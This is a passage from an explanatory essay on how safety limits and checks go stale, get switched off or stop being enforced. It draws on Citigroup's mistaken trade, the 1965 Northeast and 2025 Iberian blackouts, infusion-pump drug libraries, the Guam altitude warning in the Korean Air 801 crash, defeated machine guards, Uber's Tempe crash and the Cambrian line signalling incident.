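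Another hard block stopped any order for more than 200 million shares of one stock. These limits were very loose for the trade the trader intended, a $58 million basket of 349 stocks. The average order in that basket would be worth about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times as high.

The mistaken basket produced 711 warnings. The system put them all in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time, so a trader would have needed 40 screenfuls to read everything. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom. Because of the missing price data, it stated only that the system could not find the value. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list.

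The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion, but the rest of the basket went ahead because each block applied only to a single stock. A final window showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion. The system relied on the trader to notice this figure, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to a trading algorithm that split them into small portions to sell over the rest of the day. Seven orders did not get through because of missing data and closed markets. Other controls suspended 242 orders during trading. One of these suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. This control stopped only eight of the mistaken orders, and the regulators concluded that the old threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

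Staff were also supposed to monitor the orders. The algorithm's monitoring screen displayed 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate them. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen and cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the warnings had appeared. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a major index of European stocks had briefly fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade and later paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

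The trader was probably used to dismissing these warnings. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit in August 2020 had already found that managers did not monitor whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system. Without such monitoring, Citigroup could not tell whether the warnings were preventing mistakes or traders were dismissing them out of habit.

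### What would have stopped the mistaken orders

According to the FCA, the main missing protection was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had extended it to London. A hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have cancelled every order in the basket. The London system had this block, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithm.

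Comparing the limits for each desk and each route to the market could have revealed both gaps. The firm tested one system at a time, so its tests were unlikely to find them, and the PRA criticised the lack of tests that followed a trade through several systems. If testers had sent an implausibly large basket through a copy of the whole chain, they would have seen most of it reach the algorithm. To reproduce the misleading −58,000,000, they would also have had to disconnect the price feed.

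Citigroup added the $4 billion hard block within two weeks. It catches a mix-up between dollars and index units, which made this basket more than 7,000 times too large, but it would miss smaller errors. A trader who typed one extra zero would have created a $580 million basket, well below the new limit, and only a soft block would flag it. Lowering the hard block to $500 million would stop that order, but also any genuine basket of that size. The soft block's warning still matters, and one that showed the basket's total by itself would be harder to miss than a line at the bottom of 711.

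Merrill Lynch could have checked whether each share limit was plausible by comparing it with the number of shares normally traded in a day. It could also have tested its limits on the orders behind its 200 petitions. Since those orders had already reached the market, the limits then in force would have blocked almost none of them. Testing lower limits on the same orders, and on a few months of legitimate ones, would have shown how many mistakes each limit would prevent and how much ordinary business it would interrupt.

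## Limits that were right once and went out of date

Citigroup's 15% threshold for suspending a stock dated from the market turmoil of March 2020 and had gone out of date. Such limits are hard to find because the configuration doesn't change. An engineer who compares today's file with the copy approved two years ago will find no difference.

### How a limit goes out of date

A limit L that guards against high values must be above N, the highest value the system reaches in normal operation, or it will stop the system for no reason. It must also be below D, the lowest value that signals danger, or it will react too late. Engineers often write down only L, and the limit goes out of date when N later rises above it or D falls below it.

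Growing load raises the normal operating level. A pump alarm set at 80% of capacity stays quiet while the pump normally runs at 60%, but becomes a nuisance when demand pushes normal use to 79%, because small fluctuations then set it off. New equipment can lower the level at which damage occurs. If a factory replaces a tank that withstands 10 bar with one that withstands 8, an alarm at 9 bar no longer protects the tank.

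Better knowledge changes the estimate of D even when the physical danger stays the same. The newer German research on how hard a robot may hit a person's arm changed the estimate that integrators had used to set speed limits.

A limit that was right for one system can be wrong when copied into another. Suppose an engineer copies a joint speed limit of 1 radian per second from an arm with a reach of 0.8 m to one with a reach of 1.3 m. When the arm is fully stretched out, its tip can now move at 1.3 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s.

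A limit becomes too tight when the highest normal value rises, and too loose when the lowest dangerous value falls. People are slower to notice a limit that is too loose. If the highest normal value rises above the lowest dangerous value, no limit on that quantity will work, and the engineers have to monitor something else.

### The 1965 Northeast blackout

On the evening of 9 November 1965, a power failure spread across 80,000 square miles of the northeastern United States and Ontario and affected about 30 million people. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator that investigated it for the president, traced the start to one protective relay. This kind of relay measures the flow of electricity on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the flow passes a set value. The relay was at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, where five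 230-kilovolt lines carried power north towards Toronto.

Each line had a main relay for short circuits and a backup relay in case the main relay or a breaker failed. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had good reason to want the backup, because in 1956 a breaker had failed to open after a fault on one of the lines. The plant lost all its generation, and parts of Ontario and New York lost power. Ontario Hydro later reassessed its backup protection and, in January 1963, modified the relays to cover more kinds of failure, including a stuck breaker further down the line at Burlington. It set the relay that later started the blackout to trip at about 375 megawatts (MW).

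The line could carry considerably more than the relay's 375 MW setting. The setting had to be low because the relay also had to detect faults beyond the next switching point, and a distant fault raises the flow at the plant less than a nearby one does. In 1963, normal flows were much lower than 375 MW, so the setting left plenty of room.

By the autumn of 1965, little of this room was left. Emergency outages at a new steam plant had left Ontario short of reserves, so it was importing more power from the United States, and demand was rising as winter approached. The average flow on the line reached 356 MW, 5% below the setting. Flow always fluctuates a little, and at 5:16:11 p.m. a fluctuation raised it to the setting, so the relay disconnected the line, which was working normally.

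The power from that line moved to the other four, pushing each past its own relay's setting. All four disconnected within about two and a half seconds. The Commission estimated that the two Niagara power plants had been sending about 1,500 MW to the Toronto area. That is an average of 300 MW per line over five lines, well below the 375 MW setting, but 375 MW per line over four. The lines did not share the load evenly, but the averages show that comparing each line with its own limit was not enough, because the lines could no longer carry the load if any one of them disconnected.

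The 1,500 MW then reversed direction and surged into New York State, where the transmission system broke apart. Within four seconds of the first relay operating, the region had split into four isolated sections. Engineers at a plant on the St Lawrence River had planned for losing the lines to Canada, so five of its 16 generators disconnected automatically and the rest kept supplying nearby factories and towns. At Niagara, nobody had anticipated losing all five northern lines at once.

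Ontario Hydro officials told the Commission that the system's operators did not know about the 375 MW setting. An alarm at 90% of the setting, or about 338 MW, would already have been sounding at the average flow of 356 MW. The operators could then have reduced the flow or asked the protection engineers to recheck the relay. Raising the setting might have made the relay miss the distant faults that Ontario Hydro wanted it to detect.

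It is debatable whether the limit went out of date or was wrong from the start. Growth in demand over less than three years is predictable, and a cautious engineer might have allowed for it. But the heavy flows also came from emergency outages, which would have been much harder to predict in 1963.

### Dose limits that reach the pumps late

At Beck, everyone kept using an old value because nobody had replaced it. Hospital pharmacists may replace a value promptly while many machines keep using the old one.

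An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. A "smart" pump compares the entry with its own copy of a drug library, a file of dose limits for each drug, and warns the nurse if the dose is outside those limits. When pharmacists issue a new version of the library over the hospital's wireless network, each pump keeps checking doses against the outdated limits until it installs the update.

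DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan (2018), in *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays*, studied two years of alerts from one brand of pump at 49 US hospitals in 12 health systems. They measured the time between the replacement of a drug library and the last alert triggered by the old version. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians from 22 to 192 days. The longest delay was 661 days.

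These figures describe the slowest pumps. If a hospital updates 499 pumps in a week and the last one sits in a storeroom for six months before it triggers an alert, the measured delay for the whole hospital is six months. The measure also misses any pump that has an outdated library but never triggers an alert.

Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) analysed infusion records from three hospitals in one health system for *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*. The system issued 25 library updates in two years. Updates took at least 6 days to reach half of the pumps and at least 15 days to reach 80% of them. The average gap between updates was 28.8 days, so at least a fifth of the pumps were out of date for more than half of a typical gap.

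At each of the three hospitals, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps with outdated libraries. The researchers reported resulting false-alert figures of 18%, 24.4% and 27%. They also found two infusions of high-risk drugs, one of the anaesthetic propofol and one of potassium chloride, that the old library did not flag but the current one would have. Neither patient was harmed, according to AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. The study shows a gap in protection, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would injure someone.

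Drug library updates on infusion pumps are delayed for both technical and human reasons. *Tracking the Progress of Wireless Infusion Pump Drug Library Updates*, by Hsu, DeLaurentis and colleagues (2019), followed pumps in two hospital systems for about three months each. A pump first has to receive the new library, which then stays "pending" until installation is complete. How soon the pump receives the library depends on when somebody next switches it on and how long it stays on. Installation is faster on pumps that staff use heavily. A spare pump in a cupboard is therefore likely to be among the last to update, and staff may use it when the ward is unusually busy.

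On most pumps, the user also has to activate the new library, as Olson and Bouchard (2024) explain in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process*. In *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, 88% of respondents rated drug libraries as important or extremely important for safety, but fewer than 10% could identify the steps of an update. Only 18% knew that a pump that is switched on may not have the latest library.

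Hospitals can shorten the delay. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes how Parkview Health tests each library on a training system before sending it to the pumps. Each library typically reaches 75% of them within 72 hours, and staff then search storage units and ambulances for the rest. Olson and Bouchard's hospital also improved its activation rates, but still struggled to update every pump on time.

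Outdated limits can also lead staff to avoid the safety software on infusion pumps. A children's hospital wanted nurses to use the software for 75% of infusions, up from 46%. Of the measures the hospital tried, updating the drug library increased use and reduced alerts the most, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024).

### Protection settings in the 2025 Iberian blackout

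Sixty years after the Beck relay tripped, protection settings contributed to another large blackout, although it is less clear that these settings had gone out of date. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first European blackout of its kind, because a chain of disconnections accompanied rising voltage.

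Power plants have overvoltage protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets high enough to threaten equipment. Many of the Spanish plants were also helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plants disconnected. Spain lost roughly 2,000 MW of generation in the three main steps of this cascade, which took about 20 seconds.

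Here N is the highest voltage that the grid may reach, and L is the voltage at which a plant disconnects. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on occasion on its 400-kV network, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. A plant that followed the rules could therefore have a margin of only 0 or 5 kV between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which it disconnected. With Portugal's limit, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV.

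ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary for the press, notes that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". Some plants had thresholds below the required voltage, as Power Magazine explains, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Others measured the voltage away from their connection to the grid, where it can be different. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

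None of this shows that the settings were ever right. A threshold below the legal minimum may have been wrong since the plant opened. The phrase about "system needs" could cover settings that once suited the grid but no longer did, but the summary does not give their number or the dates when engineers chose them.

Spain's 435 kV limit is a better candidate for an outdated limit. Digital Substation traces it to a 1998 grid procedure, which predates most of Spain's wind and solar plants. Age alone does not make the limit wrong, and the panel objects to the small margin it leaves. But Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel also warned that technical rules can become outdated and called for authorities to monitor them regularly.

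The emergency plans also did not fit the danger. Both countries had systems that automatically cut off customers when the grid's frequency fell, which happens when generation is short. These systems worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the main problem was high voltage.

Better protection settings might have slowed or stopped the cascade, but the panel did not single them out as the cause. It also found that operators had to switch some voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long, and that several conventional power stations had not controlled voltage as required. Its simulations showed that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade.

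EPRI, a US electricity research institute, found in work sponsored by the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa that overvoltage protection had already disconnected generators and customers frequently. The sponsors own power plants, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the grid's voltage problems. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), asked for a review of the protection settings on the networks that connect power plants to the grid. The expert panel also recommended checking those settings and investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. Such a disconnection is easy to notice and may be a sign that N has reached L.

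### Reviews, recorded reasons and expiry dates

The simplest remedy for stale limits is to review them on fixed dates, but conditions can change quickly between reviews. If Ontario Hydro had reviewed the Beck relay every January, the last review before the blackout would have been ten months earlier. The unusually heavy flows came in the final months, so that review might have found the relay's setting still high enough. Reviewers also have to check whether a limit's value still makes sense, which Merrill Lynch did not do when it reviewed its order limits.

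A change can instead trigger a review. The American Pharmacists Association describes a health system that kept its guidance on intravenous drugs in a written policy, the pump library and the electronic health record. The health system revised its procedures so that a change to any one of these forces an update of the other two. This works for changes that somebody has to request. Gradual changes, such as growth in electricity demand, happen without a request, so a measurement has to trigger the review. For example, protection engineers could be notified when the average flow on a line passes 80% of the relay's setting.

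Checks can also be due both at regular intervals and after changes. After the Iberian blackout, the panel called for tests of whether power stations can restart without outside power. According to Digital Substation, the tests should take place every three years or after significant changes to the protection systems.

Reviewers need to know why a value was chosen. A useful record for the Beck relay might have read: "375 MW. Low enough to detect faults beyond Burlington. Assumes normal flow below 300 MW. Recheck if flow is higher or if another line is out of service." The 300 MW is invented, but with a number like it, the operators would have known when to call the engineers. The record would also have guarded against a careless correction, since somebody who knew only that the relay kept tripping might have raised the limit to 500 MW and lost the backup that Ontario Hydro had wanted since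 the failure of 1956.

Writing such a note takes a few minutes when the engineer has just done the calculation, but reconstructing it years later can take much longer. The note also goes out of date if nobody maintains it, so someone has to be responsible for doing that. For infusion pumps, the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *Ensure Safe Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* repeats advice from ISMP, a medication-safety institute, to define which committee or department owns the software and to use tracking technology to find the pumps.

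When many machines hold copies of the limits, more frequent reviews can mean that the machines spend more time running different versions. For a while after each revision of a drug library, some pumps have the new version and some the old. A hospital that needs two weeks to reach 80% of its pumps would gain little from issuing minor changes every two weeks. It could save minor changes for a scheduled release and send out only urgent corrections in between.

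An expiry date puts more pressure on the owner than a review date, because something happens if nobody acts. The designer has to decide what that is:

| When the limit expires | Relay at Beck | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| It stops applying | The line has no backup if a breaker sticks | The pump gives no warning of an overdose |
| The system blocks the action | The line disconnects, as it did in 1965 | The pump refuses to deliver the drug |
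| It stays in force and the owner gets a reminder | Heavy load can still trip the relay | Some alerts are still false or missing |

Letting a limit expire would often be worse than keeping an outdated one. In the three hospitals that Hsu and colleagues studied, at least 16% of infusions ran on outdated drug libraries. If each library had expired when its successor came out, none of these infusions would have had dose limits. The outdated libraries missed two warnings that the researchers identified, but they still contained every limit that had not changed.

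Most protective limits are therefore safer if the approval expires but the value stays in force. People can still ignore reminders to review the limit, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings at once. Sending overdue reviews to a more senior manager helps if there are few enough for the manager to read.

A temporary relaxation is different, because a stricter limit can replace it when it ends. Citigroup could have given its 15% threshold an expiry date in 2020, after which it would have returned to 5% unless somebody renewed the exception. If the market had still been turbulent then, the 5% threshold would have suspended some legitimate orders, and traders would have complained the same day.

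## Checks that people switched off

False alarms sometimes lead people to switch a check off instead of loosening its limit. In the 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, switched off almost all of the altitude warning system on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, because it kept sounding for aircraft that were in no danger. The system was still off in August 1997, when an airliner flew into a hill and 228 people died.

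### The altitude warning on Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning is a program that compares each aircraft's altitude with the lowest safe altitude for the area below it. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the program alerts an air traffic controller, who can warn the pilots. The FAA installed it on Guam's approach radar in 1990 to cover the area within 55 nautical miles (102 km) of the antenna.

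In March 1993, staff prepared a new configuration that blocked every warning within 54 nautical miles of the antenna. It was meant to be temporary, according to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. Staff on Guam, at the regional office and at the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed to it until somebody found a better way to stop the nuisance alarms, but nobody documented the agreement. The change went live in February 1995.

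The warning now worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide. As a share of the original circle, that is:

(55² − 54²) / 55² = 109 / 3,025 ≈ 3.6%

Even this figure overstates the protection the configuration provided. Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the ring lay over the sea, far from the island's hills and runways. The program was still running, but an aircraft flying straight towards the island at 300 knots would have crossed the ring in 12 seconds.

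*Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (NTSB, 2000) describes several chances the FAA had to notice the problem. In July 1995, evaluators reported that the warning was blocked, but the agency had no established policy for operating it, so they listed this as "informational" and nobody had to correct it. They also mentioned a notice to pilots, which investigators never found, and a new digital terrain map due that August. That same month, the FAA reviewed Guam in a national check of the warning's settings, and it later reported that the areas around the runways were correctly aligned at every site. New software went live in April 1996 with the same ring, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the problem.

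A 1989 accident had already shown the danger. An airliner struck cables near Kansas City's airport, in an area where the FAA had blocked the warning to reduce false alarms. The NTSB recommended keeping such areas as small as possible. The FAA issued guidance, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in January 1994, the same month the technical centre delivered Guam's new software.

### What the warning could have done for Flight 801

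Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul with 254 people on board, approached Guam at night in rain on 6 August 1997. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service for rebuilding, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying at or above a set minimum altitude until they passed each marked point. The captain went below two of these minimums too early, and the aircraft hit Nimitz Hill about three miles short of the airport.

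Investigators simulated the flight with the warning's original settings and found that an alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The radar controller would then have had to call the tower controller, who would have had to call the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time for this. It also calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact. That would have left 52 seconds for the two calls and the crew's decision.

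It is less certain that everyone would have reacted. The radar controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it to the tower, and if he was used to false alarms, he might have been slow to act on a real one. The crew had failed to act on several automatic height calls in the cockpit. A direct warning from a controller would have been harder to ignore, but the simulation could not test that.

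A second altitude warning, on Guam's long-range radar, was working normally. It used a single altitude for the whole approach instead of following the slope down to the runway, and it produced only a visual alert, which appeared about six seconds before impact.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The NTSB listed the FAA's blocking of the warning and poor management of the system as contributing factors in the accident. Putting the crew's failures first seems right, since blocking the warning did not put the aircraft on its path towards the hill. But the warning was a protection that did not depend on the crew noticing their own mistake.

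### The check of 193 sites

After the crash, the FAA recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it. In an early announcement, it said that all but two of the 192 systems in service worked properly. The other site, Aspen in Colorado, had taken its warning out of service because the mountains caused so many false alarms. The FAA then looked more closely at some of the sites:

| Check | Sites | Faults reported |
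|---|---|---|
| Recertification | 193 | Settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a new radar |
| Test flights | 23 | A blocked area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about |
| Detailed survey | 10 | Altitudes at three facilities entered as heights above the ground instead of above sea level |

At two of the three facilities with the wrong altitudes, the warning would have come hundreds of feet too low. The third was close to sea level, so the mistake made little difference. According to the survey, the mistakes were due to unclear documentation.

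Recertification found faults at about 1% of sites, while the survey found them at three out of ten. Ten sites are too few for a national estimate, but the difference suggests that recertification mainly tested whether the program ran. A later crash in Houston also suggests this. Houston had presumably passed recertification five months before a small jet crashed about two nautical miles from a runway there in January 1998. Investigators found that the warning was set to 100 feet above the ground, while FAA guidance would have given 402 feet.

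The FAA restored Guam's warning on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, by adjusting its settings to reduce false alarms. Switching the warning off had been a temporary solution, but it lasted two and a half years. The repaired system still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day.

### The arithmetic of 18 false alarms a day

Eighteen alarms a day come to 6,570 a year. Suppose that an aircraft near Guam gets dangerously low once in ten years, and that the warning always catches it. The probability that any particular alarm is real is then:

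real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 1 / (1 + 65,700) ≈ 0.0015%

A better detector would still produce mostly false alarms, because real danger is so rare. If engineers removed 90% of the false alarms, 6,570 would remain for every real one.

Switching the warning off is tempting because it would seem useless to most controllers. If one controller at a time covers the radar in eight-hour shifts, and each works 220 shifts a year, each would hear about 1,300 false alarms a year and about 40,000 in a 30-year career. More than half would retire without ever hearing a real alarm.

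The calculation looks different for the passengers. If each false alarm takes 15 seconds, the 65,700 alarms use about 274 hours of attention in ten years. If the one real alarm has an even chance of saving an aircraft with 254 people on board, it saves 127 lives on average, or one for about every two hours of attention. If controllers have become so used to false alarms that the chance is only 5%, the warning still saves one life for about every 22 hours. This leaves out any accident that the distraction might cause, but that risk would have to be considerable to justify switching the warning off.

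Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings were nuisances in centres that handle aircraft en route, and 61% in facilities nearer airports. That is about ten nuisance warnings for every useful one en route, and fewer than two near airports. These ratios are much better than the one in the Guam example because the researchers judged alerts by how long they lasted and how controllers responded, so a useful alert did not necessarily mean that an aircraft was about to crash.

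The FAA report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems completely.

People can also defeat an alarm without changing its configuration. In October 1996, a light aircraft crashed in Maryland, killing three people. The air traffic control system had generated four altitude warnings, but none of the controllers remembered seeing or hearing them. An NTSB investigator visited the radar room and found heavy paper over its only altitude-warning speaker, apparently held on with masking tape.

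### Ways to quieten an alarm

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a program wait until a problem persists, but this also delays real alarms. At Dulles airport near Washington, the program raised an alarm only after two radar readings had shown an aircraft below the altitude limit, or three had predicted that it would be. In June 1994, a small jet crashed there, killing all 12 people on board. The alarm never sounded because only one reading had shown the jet below the limit.

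Another approach is to let controllers silence one alarm at a time. After the Maryland crash, the NTSB asked for a way to mute an alert briefly and for a computer record of each muting. The FAA replied that its next radar display system would let a controller stop the sound by pressing a key, while the warning stayed on the screen until the aircraft was no longer too low. The system would also record every blocked alert. Engineers could use these records to find which hills or flight paths cause most of the nuisance alarms, then adjust the settings there and leave the rest of the circle unchanged.

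### Defeated guards on machines

Factory workers face a similar choice with guards, such as a gate that stops a machine when someone opens it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) drew on a general questionnaire answered by about 1,000 safety experts and detailed data on about 200 machines. It was written for HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers. The experts estimated that people had bypassed the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or some of the time, according to a press statement on the website of HVBG's successor, DGUV.

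In the newer German survey, published as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people defeated guards temporarily on 17.2% of machines and permanently on another 10%. Most respondents thought defeating guards had become less common over the previous decade. They may be right, but the two surveys are hard to compare because the organisers of the newer one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media and asked them for estimates. In woodworking and metalworking, the newer estimate was still 39.6%.

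Respondents most often saw people defeat guards while clearing faults (63%), setting up machines (52%) or repairing them (51%). In these jobs, workers often need to watch a moving part closely, which they can't do if opening the gate stops the machine. According to DGUV's page on the 2006 project, some maintenance cannot begin until somebody bypasses a protective device. Telling workers to leave the guard alone does not solve this, because they need a mode that lets the machine move slowly with the gate open, such as the one that limits many robots to 250 mm/s.

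Inconvenience also seems to affect which devices people defeat. About 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as gates, while 15% said the same of light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

Half of the respondents reported a case, in their own company or one they supervised, in which a superior knew that a guard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the share of permanently defeated guards was almost twice as high. Tolerant managers may encourage the practice, but companies with badly designed machines may also have more reason to tolerate it. The practice can also start with the supplier. About a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat guards, and a few reported machines that arrived with substitute parts for bypassing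 the guard's switch.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's engineers disabled a safety system and built in a delay to avoid false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

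Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that this system switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

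Uber's own software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software waited one second before braking, so that it could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. Uber said it had added the delay because a false alarm could cause a violent manoeuvre. If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

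The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited for one second, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

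Removing the delay would not have prevented the crash. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking within Uber's limits from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph. The software would not have braked even that much, because doing so could not have prevented the crash.

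The Volvo system might have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and in 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 or 44 mph shortly before the crash, at the edge of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model with a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

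With the Volvo system off and its own braking restricted, Uber depended on the operator. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and during that period it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

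By December 2018, Uber had changed the frequency of its radars, agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and resumed testing with Volvo's system switched on. It had also removed the delay and let braking force build up four times as fast. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so that result does not show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

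### Is a deliberate decision a misconfiguration?

"Misconfiguration" seems an odd word for these cases, because the FAA and Uber chose the settings on purpose. A bad decision is different from a mistake in a configuration file, and not every disabled check is an error, since people sometimes have good reasons to disable one.

A disabled check is a misconfiguration only if somebody still relies on it. Aspen's altitude warning was out of service, but the FAA said it had told pilots, so they could allow for its absence. Operating without the warning was therefore a decision rather than a misconfiguration, whether or not it was a good decision.

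The staff on Guam who asked for the change presumably knew what they had done, but it became a misconfiguration as knowledge of it faded. FAA rules allowed them to block the warning temporarily but called for a brief written report to the agency's air traffic directorate. By April 1997, even the agency's evaluators did not mention that the warning was off. When the NTSB asked for the reasons, the FAA could not produce them. A later FAA account, *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, attributes the change to "reliability concerns".

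The objection is stronger for Uber. Both companies knew that the Volvo system was off, and Uber trained its operators in the limitations of its own software. Nobody at Uber was counting on the Volvo system to brake. Uber's mistake was to think one operator could replace it, so a check of the configuration would have found the settings the engineers intended.

Bypassed machine guards can fall into either category. A fitter who bypasses a gate for ten minutes and stays beside the machine has made a decision. If the gate is still bypassed when the night shift arrives, the next worker may rely on protection that is no longer there. DGUV considers permanently defeated guards particularly dangerous for this reason.

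The distinction affects how an organisation can find the problem. Comparing Guam's settings with the approved version would have revealed no difference, as with an outdated limit. A list of disabled checks could have helped if it named the substitute protection as well as the reason, the owner and an expiry date. When a limit drops out without anyone's decision, nobody may know enough to write such an entry, but on Guam several people did. They would have had to write that, while the check was off, only the cruder warning on the long-range radar and the attention of controllers and pilots protected aircraft inside the 54-mile circle.

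## Limits that were on file but not in force

Some limits stop applying without anyone deciding that they should, unlike the altitude warning on Guam. In October 2017, a signalling computer on a Welsh railway restarted and lost seven speed restrictions, but the signallers' screen still showed all seven as active.

### From the stored file to the running monitor

Many systems give the monitor its own copy of the limits, as FANUC's robot controller does. That copy is often in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the computer restarts or loses power, so the limits have to be copied again successfully each time.

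One limit can therefore have three different values at once: the stored value in the file, the enforced value in the monitor's memory, and the displayed value on a screen. People mostly check the screen, so it matters where the displayed value comes from.

| Where the displayed value comes from | What a correct number on the screen proves |
|---|---|
| The stored file | Somebody saved the right number |
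| The monitor's last report | The monitor had the right number when it last reported |
| The monitor's memory, read at that moment | The monitor has the right number now |

Displaying the stored file is easiest for the programmer, but it doesn't show which limits the monitor is using. FANUC's readback step shows the monitor's own copy instead. A display based on the monitor's last report, like the one the Welsh signallers had, is correct as long as reports keep arriving. If they stop, the old number stays on the screen and looks the same as a fresh one.

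### Seven speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the west coast of Wales. Since 2011, trains there have run without trackside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train instructions by radio on how far it may go and how fast. The driver sees the speed limit on a display in the cab, and equipment on the train automatically supervises its speed.

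*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how signallers impose a temporary speed restriction. They enter the place and the speed at a terminal. A server saves the entry in a database and passes it to the radio block centre, the computer that writes the messages to the trains. The line has no trackside signs for temporary restrictions. Drivers are supposed to read about the restrictions in a weekly notice, but the system does not rely on drivers remembering them.

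Seven temporary restrictions were in place in October 2017. All of them protected level crossings where people could not otherwise see a train early enough to cross safely.

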